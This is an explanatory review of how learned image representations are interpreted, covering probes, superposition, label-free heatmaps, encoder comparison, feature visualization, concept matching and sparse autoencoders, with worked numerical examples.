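# Learned image representations: why explanation tools do not by themselves give understanding, and how understanding can be tested

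## What is a learned image representation, and what is there to explain?

A learned image representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture. The network is called an encoder, and other programs use its output in place of the picture. Image search, the analysis of tissue slides and satellite photographs, robot control and chatbots that accept pictures all use embeddings. Because one encoder serves so many purposes, people want to know what it has learned from its training images. Researchers have built tools that produce heatmaps, example images, synthetic pictures or short descriptions to help explain this. Whether people who see this output understand the encoder is a separate question, and answering it requires clear terms for what there is to understand.

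### From picture to vector

An encoder is a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns a vector *f(x)*, an ordered list of *D* numbers. Many current encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that update each vector using information from the others. The output is one vector per patch and usually one for the whole image. A 256-by-256-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches yields 256 patch vectors. Each vector has 1,536 numbers in the largest version of Meta's encoder DINOv2 and 4,096 in the largest version of its successor DINOv3, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025).

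Similar images get nearby vectors. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) use it to map a photograph, marking one patch and colouring every other patch by how similar its vector is. Experiments are needed to find out what makes images similar in this sense. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) sorted image vectors into clusters and checked which human labels predicted the cluster. Some clusters corresponded to the object in the picture, and others to scenery, material, texture or a combination of these, so two images can be neighbours for different reasons in different parts of the same space.

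### Three ways to train an encoder

In supervised training, people label the images, and training adjusts the network's weights until a final layer outputs the right label. The encoder is everything before that final layer. The labels determine which differences between images the encoder has to preserve. If two dog breeds have separate labels, their vectors must differ enough for the final layer to tell them apart, but training does not reward the network for separating two photographs with the same label. Google's JFT, one dataset used for this kind of training, had 300 million labelled images.

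Image-text training, best known from CLIP and SigLIP, replaces the labels with captions from the web. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, which process about 32,000 image-caption pairs at a time. Training combines every image vector with every text vector, roughly a billion combinations, and adjusts both encoders so that a simple formula can separate the matching combinations from the rest. The training data contained 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages.

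Self-supervised training uses images alone. In the DINO family, a "student" network receives a small crop of a picture and has to produce the vector that a "teacher" network computes from the full picture. In a companion task, the student receives the picture with some patches blanked out and has to match the teacher's vectors for those patches. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student, so its vectors don't depend on human judgement. *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports that DINOv3 was trained this way on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. Any groupings of images that result have no names. The distinction between the training types has since become less clear, because SigLIP 2 adds student-teacher tasks of this kind in the last fifth of its training.

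### Why a vector is harder to explain than a label

A classifier outputs a label with a score. If a network labels a photograph "tabby cat", one can ask which pixels raised the score for that label, and a heatmap is a sensible way to answer. An encoder outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers, no single one of which is its answer. Asking which parts of the image "supported" the vector is therefore meaningless until someone chooses a specific quantity to explain. Laina and colleagues observed in 2022 that work on interpreting vision networks had dealt overwhelmingly with fully supervised models, which is probably one reason so many tools start from a label.

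Anyone explaining a learned image representation has to choose what to explain. They can take one image's vector and look for the parts of the image it depends on most, or take two images and look for what brings their vectors close together. They can take a single feature, meaning a pattern in images that some part of the representation responds to, and look for what activates it. Or they can describe the groupings in the whole space. These approaches can give different answers. For example, the vectors of two holiday photographs may be close together because of the beach behind the people, even if each vector on its own depends mostly on the people.

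*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat this choice as a hypothesis and test it. Its evidence is mixed. In some networks, a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of performance on the task. In others, researchers found single units with a recognisable meaning and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them. A tool that produces clear pictures for single units does not establish that the network organises its computation by single units.

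### Three meanings of "what the model has learned"

The claim that an encoder has learned about colour could mean that one can read colour out of the vector, that changing the colours in an image changes the vector, or that later computation uses the colour information in the vector. Sometimes only one or two of these are true, and this happens more often than one might expect.

Researchers usually read information out of a representation with a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and is trained on images with known labels. If the probe predicts the label on new images, the vector contains that information in an easily accessible form. The probe has to be simple because raw pixels already contain everything an encoder could extract from the picture, so with an unlimited probe the best representation of an image would be the image itself. But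 a simple probe also misses some information. Laina and colleagues give the example of four well-separated clusters (red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles) arranged so that a straight line can divide the shapes but not the colours. A linear probe for colour then scores 50%, which is chance, although every cluster has exactly one colour.

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a related effect in two real models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl. Both are vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model. Linear probes read an object's identity and typical colour less well from the encoder alone, but recovered them later, inside the language model. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

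The second sense, which image changes alter the vector, needs no labels. If the vector for a cat stays the same when the camera moves around the cat, the encoder is invariant to viewpoint. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, count such invariance among the properties that make a representation usable, because later stages can then be simpler. Training that matches a crop to the full picture builds in some invariance, because it favours vectors that cropping barely changes. Two images with exactly the same vector are interchangeable for any system that receives only the vector. A difference between vectors is less informative, because brightening a photograph may change its vector without affecting the programs that use it.

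Finding out what later computation uses requires intervening on the network. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on an empty grid until it made no errors. They trained probes to read the count at each layer. They also used activation patching, copying vectors from the network's run on one image into its run on another, and checked whether the answer changed.

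Experimenters ran a shape-counting network on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one of them removed. In the middle layers, they copied the vector of the shape present in both images from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The answer changed from one to two, although probes could decode the count from such vectors only poorly. In the final layers, probes could decode the count from shape vectors with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors did not change the answer. Probes could decode the count from the whole-image vector by the middle layers, but replacing that vector affected the answer only at the end of the network. The pattern held across 20 image pairs. However, the experiment used only one network and toy images, and part of the pattern follows from the design, since the final classifier reads only the whole-image vector.

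*Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced which patch vectors drive a vision-language model's answer and found that influential vectors often lay outside the region of the relevant object.

When many systems share an encoder, "later computation" differs from one system to another, so anyone claiming that information is used has to specify which system uses it. The counting network did not use its last patch vectors, but a program for outlining objects would take patch vectors from DINOv3. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone who adapts a model to a new purpose needs the right information in a usable format, whatever the original network did with it.

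### When do activations represent something?

Machine-learning researchers call any internal vector a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science require more before they say that an internal state represents a property of the world. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned their requirements into three testable conditions for activations, the numbers a network computes on a given input. Harding wrote about language models, but the conditions also apply to image encoders, such as one whose vectors feed a program that draws boxes around faces.

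The first condition is that the vectors carry information about whether a face is present. If *Z* is the property and *h* is the vector, this information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about *Z* before seeing the vector minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so subtracting that loss from the initial uncertainty gives a minimum for the information. If half the photographs show a face, the initial uncertainty is one bit, and an average probe loss of 0.2 bits means the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a face is present.

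The box-drawing program must also use that information. To test this, we can alter the vector so that probes predict less accurately whether there is a face, keep the other information in it unchanged, and check whether the boxes get worse. Changing only the face information is hard because the same numbers carry information about many properties.

The remaining condition is that misrepresentation must be possible. If a photograph of a wall socket that looks like a face produces the activations typical of faces, and the program draws a box around the socket, the vector has misrepresented the socket. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose testing this condition by copying the face information into the vector of a photograph without a face, which should predictably make the program more likely to report a face.

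Baker and colleagues, who discuss the socket in connection with a face-responsive area of the human brain, show why an account of representation needs to allow for error. If correlation alone determined what the activations represent, they would represent "face or socket" and would never be wrong. Responding to the socket as a face is a mistake only relative to the task of finding people. A self-supervised encoder's training objective doesn't refer to faces, so until someone gives the encoder a task, it is unclear what would make the socket's vector an error.

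Philosophers dispute this condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task. Harding calls the conditions building blocks and does not insist that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. In practice, inferring use from information causes more trouble. Hu and colleagues describe how researchers in earlier studies decoded a property from a network and were tempted to conclude that the network used it. The counting experiment undermines that inference.

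### Units, features and superposition

A unit is a single neuron or channel of the network, and in the final vector it is one of the *D* numbers. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. This makes an encoder harder to explain than if each unit responded to one feature, such as fur or printed text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, the proportion of polysemantic units increases with depth.

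The leading account of why this happens is superposition: a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Two units are enough to show it. Let fur, wheels and printed text each have a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. The two units then take these values:

| The image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| fur only | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| a wheel only | −0.87 | 0.5 |
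| printed text only | 0 | −1 |
| fur and a wheel | 0 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 is polysemantic. It gives 0.5 for both fur and a wheel, so the images that activate it most would show dogs and cars. The vector as a whole still separates the features. Multiplying it by a feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives that feature's score. The fur-only image scores about 1 for fur and −0.5 for each of the others, so a rule that ignores negative scores recovers the content exactly.

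Features stored this way interfere with each other. An image with fur and a wheel scores 0.5 on both, as if each were half present, and an image with all three features gives the same vector as an image with none. Such overlaps are rare if the features are rare. If each appears independently in one image in a hundred, two or more appear together in about three images in ten thousand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference. With thousands of units, there is room for far more directions that are almost at right angles and so hardly interfere.

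Polysemantic units and superposition are related but different, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses. For example, two features at right angles do not overlap, but each unit still responds to both if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the units' axes. The paper also questions whether a feature is always a single direction, as the superposition account assumes. If superposition does hold in a given encoder, examining its units one by one will not produce a list of what it has learned. Sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to find the underlying directions, are meant to supply that list, although Hu and colleagues note that the features they return are not the only possible decomposition. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a further bias in any such analysis: simple linear features are easy to discover, while others that matter for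 behaviour can stay hidden from anyone who does not already know what to look for.

This difficulty remains even when all the data are available. Anyone who has an encoder's weights can print every one of them, compute every intermediate number for any image, change any of those numbers and repeat the experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that hardly any natural science has such access to what it studies. Yet Harding observes that a complete account of the arithmetic reveals very little about how a network handles higher-level properties such as "face" or "fur". *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes the same complaint about networks that tell cats from dogs.

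## How do tools explain an image embedding that carries no label?

Because an embedding has no single score to explain, most label-free heatmap methods first reduce the vector to one number. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) applies existing tools to an auxiliary function that does this reduction. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), which introduces a self-supervised encoder whose vectors are mostly zeros, uses the vector's squared length.

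*Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) instead explains each number in the embedding separately. It computes how strongly each location in the image influences each number, which gives one heatmap per number. A thousand heatmaps are too many to look through, so the paper merges them, which loses information. If a location has the values −1, 1, 0 and 0 in four heatmaps, the mean is 0, although the location influences two of the numbers. Averaging the absolute values avoids this cancellation but tends to colour most of the picture. The variance gives a sparser map, but it is zero for a location with the value 1 in every heatmap, although that location influences every number.

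### Hiding parts of the image

Masking avoids the merging step because it compares whole vectors. *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) takes its procedure from RISE, an earlier tool for classifiers. RISE hides random parts of an image and records how the score for a chosen class changes. RELAX replaces the class score with the similarity between the masked image's embedding and the original's.

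The program first embeds the full image, giving a vector *h*. It then draws a random 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones and enlarges it to the size of the image, with soft edges. Multiplying the image by this mask leaves it visible where the mask is 1 and blacks it out where the mask is 0. The program embeds the masked copy and computes its cosine similarity *s* to *h*. After *N* masks, the importance of a pixel *p* is the average of the mask values at that pixel, each weighted by the similarity its mask produced:

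R(p) = (1/N) · Σₙ s(h, hₙ) · Mₙ(p)

Mₙ(p) is the value of mask *n* at pixel *p*, and hₙ is the embedding of the copy of the image with that mask applied. A small example, with invented similarities, uses a photograph whose four quarters show a bird's head, its body, sky and grass.

| Mask | Visible quarters | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | head, sky | 0.8 |
| 2 | body, grass | 0.5 |
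| 3 | head, body | 0.9 |
| 4 | sky, grass | 0.2 |

The head is visible in masks 1 and 3, so its score is (0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.425. The body gets 0.35, the sky 0.25 and the grass 0.175. Most of the sky's score comes from mask 1, where the head is also visible. With thousands of random masks, each region appears with every other about equally often, so these coincidences average out. But a region with no influence still gets a positive score, so only the differences within a map are informative.

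Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks per image. They state that this keeps the error of a score below 0.01 with 99% probability, but by their formula, the error is only guaranteed to be below about 0.03. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 with the same probability would take about 26,500 masks.

They tested the method on one supervised and two self-supervised encoders. For SimCLR, a self-supervised encoder, the highest point of the map fell on an annotated object in 68.7% of images from the PASCAL VOC collection, against about 60% for the best gradient-based map. On the COCO collection, the figures were 85.2% and 76%. This measure favours maps that highlight objects, so a correct map of an encoder that relies on the background will score badly.

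Thirteen people also picked the map they preferred for each of ten images. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes and a variant of it received 29. Some participants said they preferred its focus on whole objects to the edges that the gradient methods highlighted. Participants judged how the maps looked and did not have to use them to predict or decide anything.

Later work produced such maps faster and added a measure of their certainty. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to produce, in one pass, a mask that shows as little of the picture as possible while keeping the embedding similar. On one photograph of animals, the mask for a supervised encoder covered the ears and face of one animal. The mask for DINO covered all the animals completely, and those for SimCLR and SwAV included background.

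*REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) estimates the probability that a pixel is important by repeating the masking procedure ten times and checking how often the pixel's score exceeds the average of its map. A pixel can be certainly important even when its exact score is uncertain. For example, if every score above 2 counts as important, a pixel with a score of 5.6 ± 1.2 is certainly important.

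### Why "where" is not "what"

In the bird example, the head has the highest score. The encoder may be responding to its red colour, the texture of the feathers, the outline of the beak or the presence of an animal's head. Hiding the head removes all of these at once, so the four similarities are consistent with any of them. Using more masks makes the location more precise but does not resolve this ambiguity.

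*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for bird species classifiers usually point to the head or upper body whatever the species, so the maps for different species look almost the same. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats this as a basic limit of heatmaps, because people must guess which feature the model used and may guess wrong.

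Two patches can have similar vectors because of their position in the image, but a person who sees them highlighted together will probably look for a similarity in what they show. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, sorted patch vectors from many images into clusters and checked where in the frame each cluster appeared. In an encoder called MAE, certain intermediate vectors from the bottom-left corner fell in the same cluster whatever the corner showed. The patch vectors of DINOv3-Large had strong artifacts along the image border.

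Searching for similar images can narrow the guess about what a heatmap means. *Rectified LpJEPA* shows heatmaps for a photograph of a cat with a laptop behind it. For one version of the encoder, much of the highlighting lay on the background, and a search for similar images with the same encoder tended to return laptops. When the experimenters cropped the laptop out, the highlighting moved to the cat and the search returned cats. The search results suggested that the laptop was the part of the background that mattered, which the heatmap alone could not show. The paper demonstrates this on a few pictures and limits its conclusion to them.

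### What brings two items together

People who use embeddings often want to know why a search returned a particular picture. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, adapted RISE masking to the distance between two items. They keep one item fixed as the reference, such as a caption or a photograph of a fly, and mask only the other, such as a photograph of a bee. For each masked copy, they compute the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) to the reference.

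Weighting the masks by these distances did not work because the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so all masks had nearly the same weight. A formula that exaggerated the differences helped only when it was retuned for every pair. The method therefore uses only the order of the distances. It adds up the masks of the nearest 10% of copies, subtracts those of the farthest 10% and discards the rest. Areas with positive values bring the picture closer to the reference, and areas with negative values push it away.

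For the bee and the fly, the wings were positive and the stripes on the bee's back were negative. In a photograph of a dog and a car, the car was positive when the reference showed a car, and the dog was positive when it showed a dog. A picture therefore has a separate map for each reference. These image pairs are an easy test, however, because the "embedding" was a classifier's 1,000 class scores, which Meijer and Bos chose because they could interpret them. They also used real CLIP embeddings with captions as references, and those maps were somewhat less sharp.

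Small amounts of noise in the bee photograph hardly changed the map, with an average relative change of 0.06 when the reference was the fly and 0.04 when it was another bee. The map also has to depend on the model. When Meijer and Bos scrambled the network's weights layer by layer, the correlation with the original map immediately fell to 0.30 or less. But scrambling a single layer sometimes left the map almost intact, with a correlation of up to 0.92, and they could not explain why.

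The map also depends on how much of the picture each mask leaves visible. In a comparison of a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels when each mask left between 1% and 10% of the picture visible, and the body of the car when each left 20% to 90% visible. Both maps may be correct, since a wheel on its own could belong to a bicycle and a wheel on a car does not, but someone shown only one map would miss what the other shows.

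Distance Explainer locates the areas that make two items' embeddings closer together or farther apart. It does not identify the property involved, so it cannot show whether the bee's wings resemble a fly's in outline, transparency or pattern. Meijer and Bos interpreted the maps themselves and tested no users. They leave open whether the maps help non-experts.

For captions, newer methods divide the similarity further. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) divides it among pairs of one image patch and one word. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) applies this idea to CLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2. It tests the explanations on grids of four pictures, such as a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, by measuring how much of the explanation connects each word with the right picture. A word narrows down what the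 highlighted patches represent, but a link between "koala" and the koala's patches doesn't show whether the ears or the fur produced it.

Another kind of map takes less computation because it skips the masking. It compares each patch's own vector with a caption such as "a photo of an elephant" and colours the patch by the similarity. Such a map can be wrong even about which part of the image matters. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, checked how often the object's patches score higher on average than the background. For a standard supervised vision transformer, the object scored higher in 98.4% of images. The figure was 2.0% and 4.3% for two of the original CLIP models, and 22.5% for a SigLIP model that they trained themselves. A viewer who trusts such a map of CLIP will nearly always conclude that the model relies on the background.

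Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a toy one-layer transformer can achieve the same optimal classification with infinitely many weight settings, some of which give normal maps and others inverted ones. A model can therefore be accurate even if its patch vectors don't match the image content at their locations. Masking avoids this problem because it measures a region's effect on the final embedding.

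### Comparing two encoders

Example images can show properties that a heatmap cannot. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) uses example images to compare two encoders, A and B. Its method, RDX, looks for sets of images that A places close together but B does not.

Distances in two different spaces are not comparable, so RDX replaces them with ranks. If image *j* is the nearest neighbour of image *i* in A, the pair has rank 1 there. A second formula compares the ranks of the pair in the two encoders:

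G = tanh( γ · (rank in A − rank in B) / (smaller of the two ranks) )

The division gives priority to pairs that are close in at least one encoder. With γ = 0.1, a pair with rank 1 in A and 101 in B gets tanh(−10), which is almost −1. A pair with ranks 500 and 600 also differs by 100 places but gets only about −0.02. RDX then sorts the images into clusters whose members have strongly negative values with one another, and shows nine images from each cluster in a grid.

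Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested whether RDX could find differences they had created. They copied a bird model that describes each photograph with 112 scores for human-defined concepts, leaving out the score for spotted wings. The grids for the reduced copy mixed birds with and without spots, while those for the full model showed mostly spotted wings. An older method that breaks each representation into separate concepts produced grids that looked the same for both models and were unrelated to spots. Across all experiments, RDX also scored higher than the older methods on the share of image pairs in its grids that are closer in A than in B, but this measure favors RDX because it selects images for that property.

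The comparison of DINO and DINOv2 is more informative, because nobody knew the answer beforehand. On photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, linear probes reached nearly the same accuracy with both models (91.8% with DINO and 92.1% with DINOv2), but the models grouped the photographs differently. Some grids specific to DINO showed various primates behind fences, or blurry pictures apparently taken through glass. DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and white-cheeked gibbons.

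An RDX grid shows nine images that one encoder treats as more alike than the other does. The viewer has to work out what the images have in common and which part of each image is responsible. This can be hard. When Kondapaneni and colleagues compared CLIP with a version further trained on nature photographs, four of the five grids specific to the retrained version each contained a single species of maple, which they knew from the dataset's labels. They considered the differences between maples too subtle for most people and had ChatGPT-4o describe the grids. They recruited no participants, so it is unknown whether people would have seen the pattern. They also found that only some of the differences between the two encoders affected classification.

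### Changing the image on purpose

A more direct way to find out which property matters is to change one and measure how far the embedding moves. *CI-JEPA* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) does this with photographs of flowers. It starts from I-JEPA, a self-supervised method in which a network predicts the vectors of hidden image regions from the visible ones. It then adds a second training task, predicting how the vectors will change after a given edit.

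Dutta and colleagues compared three edits by measuring the straight-line distance between the embeddings before and after each one. Covering the centre of the flower moved the embedding by 4.42 on average, tinting the background by 3.48 and blurring the background by 2.83. They had hoped for this order, because the flower should matter more than the background. But covering the centre moved the embedding only 1.27 times as far as tinting the background, so the background still had considerable influence.

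These distances also depend on the strength and area of each edit, which Dutta and colleagues did not match, so a darker tint or a larger patch over the flower could change their order. They also did not report the same distances for the ordinary I-JEPA, so the experiment cannot show whether the additional training made the encoder more selective. A linear probe on the further-trained encoder identified the flower species with 78.14% accuracy, against 77.55% for the ordinary version, a difference of six images out of 1,020 in the validation set. The experiment did not include any users.

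The output in this case is one distance per edit. It measures how far a chosen change moves the embedding, but not in which direction or whether the move would affect any program that uses the embedding. How well it identifies which visual property caused the shift depends on the edit. Tinting changes colour and leaves outlines alone, so a large shift points to colour. Covering the centre of a flower removes its colour, texture and shape together, so the result is as ambiguous as a mask's. Recolouring the centre while keeping its shape would test colour separately, but the experimenter has to suspect colour before making the edit.

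## How do tools show and name the features inside a representation?

Some tools start from a single unit, or a direction in the representation, and search for images or words that match its activations, so the experimenter does not have to suspect a property in advance. The simplest of these tools searches a collection of photographs.

### Top-activating images

A program runs the whole collection through the encoder, records how active the chosen unit is on each photograph, and displays the photographs with the highest values. In a vision transformer, a unit has one value per patch, so the program first reduces these to one number per photograph, usually the mean. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) uses the top five images for each feature and marks where the feature is active by either hiding all other patches or laying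 a heatmap over the image.

Five photographs are a very small sample of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how small for units in ResNet-50, an older supervised classifier. They set each unit's activation to zero, one unit at a time, and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on every photograph in a test collection. They ranked the photographs by the unit's activation and added up the changes, starting with the photograph that activated the unit most.

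| Photographs included | Average share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 15 | 0.258% |
| top 100 | 1.522% |
| top 2% | 10.22% |
| top 10% | 31.42% |
| top 50% | 77.46% |

A photograph in the top 15 contributes almost nine times as much to the unit's effect as an average one, but nearly all of the effect comes from the thousands of photographs outside the top 15. These figures are for a classifier. They could be different for DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels, because it has no classification accuracy to measure.

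The missing photographs matter because their content often differs from that of the ones shown. One ResNet-50 unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Another responded to birds at every activation level, but the kind of bird varied with the level. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which uses CLIP to describe units automatically, reports that its descriptions tended to fit the top 0.1% of images, while the top 1% and 5% began to include quite different things. Colours stayed more consistent over this wider range than objects did, perhaps because the collection contained few pictures of each object.

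Even the top images can leave a feature's meaning unclear, because properties occur together. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows a feature whose top images suggest pale tail feathers. The same images also fit a feature for the tail's pose, for its prominence, or for birds in flight.

### Feature visualization

Feature visualization computes a new image instead of searching for one, so it can separate properties that always occur together in photographs. It looks for the image *x* that maximises

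a(x) − λ · R(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for not looking like a natural image, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To visualize a direction *d* instead of a unit, a(x) becomes the product *d* · *f(x)*.

The program starts from random noise. It computes how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that without any penalty, the image fills with noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs.

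Constraints remove these patterns but also add something to the picture that does not come from the model. The article sorts them into three families. The first makes the image smoother by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image at every step. This also suppresses real edges, so the picture for a unit that responds to fine lines may not show them. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that survive such changes, as noise usually does not.

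The strongest constraint is a generative model trained on real images. It gives the most photorealistic results, but makes it unclear which parts of the picture the unit responds to and which parts the generator added. If a unit responds only to fur, for example, the generator might add a whole dog. According to *Sparks of Explainability*, all such constraints are stand-ins for the structure of natural images, which is hard to match exactly with a penalty.

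More recent methods take more of the picture from real photographs. MACO, which *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses as a comparison, treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It fixes each wave's strength at the value found in a typical photograph, which sets the balance of coarse and fine detail, and optimises only the waves' positions.

VITAL changes the generated image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of reference images, rather than maximising the chosen unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the reference images are the image patches that activate it most. VITAL also weights each activation by how much it contributed to the chosen unit. This is meant to keep grass out of the image for a unit that responds to beaks, even though grass often appears in photographs of birds.

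Görgün and colleagues developed VITAL partly because older methods produced repetitive, hard-to-read pictures on large modern networks, including vision transformers. VITAL's pictures are clearer, but for units inside the network they draw on the image patches that activate each unit most. A viewer could look at those patches directly, so the pictures are not an independent check on them.

A feature visualization shows one extreme point of a unit's range. In *Feature Visualization*, the picture for one unit contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When the program computed several pictures together and favoured differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. Fur texture was a better description of the feature. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled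 dog fur.

For another unit, the same procedure produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars. However, the reward for variety can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. None of these pictures show what activates a unit moderately. To see that, one needs photographs from across the whole range of activation.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) described each unit with a word instead of a picture. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with colours, materials, object parts and objects labelled pixel by pixel, and textures and scenes labelled for whole images. They then scored every unit against 1,197 of these concepts.

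The method first finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the collection. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks the region *M* above that level. It then compares *M* with the region *L* that carries the concept's label:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over the images, and IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels in total, the regions labelled "dog" cover 3,000, and 800 pixels belong to both. The union is 3,200 pixels, so the score is 800/3,200, or 0.25. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labelled with the one that has the highest score.

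This cut-off is lenient. If the unit's regions and the concept's regions are the same size, the unit passes when about 8% of each area overlaps the other. A unit labelled "dog" may therefore have most of its strongest responses outside dogs. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

The list of concepts is a more serious limit. A unit that responds reliably to something missing from Broden gets a low score or the nearest label. For example, people labelled one unit "windows", but the method labelled it "chequered". In the lowest layer of one network, raters accepted the method's labels for 37% of the units they considered interpretable, compared with 82% for labels written by people. In the highest layer, where the list fits better, the figures were 71% and 91%.

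The same limit affects comparisons between encoders. The early self-supervised networks in the experiment had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input contains no colour. A low count means only that few units match the list, and the other units may respond to patterns that nobody had labelled.

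Network Dissection also uses only the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) applied concept matching to several activation ranges and found that the same unit matched different concepts in different ranges.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are worth labelling by rotating a representation at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserved all the information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The original units therefore match nameable concepts better than arbitrary directions do. Other directions could match concepts even better, and sparse autoencoders are one way to search for them.

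### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that takes a vector *e* from the image encoder and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has an encoding step and a decoding step, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write as

z = σ( W_enc (e − b_pre) + b_enc )

ê = W_dec z + b_pre

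The first line computes a score for every dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of these scores to zero. The result *z* is the sparse code. The second line multiplies each remaining score by its entry's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get ê, a reconstruction of the original vector. The two *b* terms are learned constants.

In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the *K* highest scores. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between *e* and ê. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes other versions that have no fixed *K* and instead minimize this distance plus a penalty for active entries.

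The expansion factor is the size of the dictionary divided by the length of the vector. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote DINOv2 vectors of 768 numbers with a dictionary of 32,000 directions, an expansion factor of about 42. They allowed eight active entries per patch on average. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) uses smaller dictionaries for vectors of the same length, with 3,072 directions (96 active) for whole images and 8,192 (12 active) for patches. No rule sets these numbers, and they affect which features the SAE finds.

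The earlier two-unit example can show a small reconstruction. The dictionary holds the same three directions: fur (0.87, 0.5), wheel (−0.87, 0.5) and printed text (0, −1). The constants are zero, both steps use the same directions, negative scores become zero, and *K* is 2.

| Step | Photograph of a furry animal | Photograph with fur and a wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Vector *e* | (0.9, 0.4) | (0, 1) |
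| Scores for fur, wheel, text | 0.98, −0.58, −0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| Code *z* | 0.98, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Reconstruction ê | (0.85, 0.49) | (0, 0.5) |

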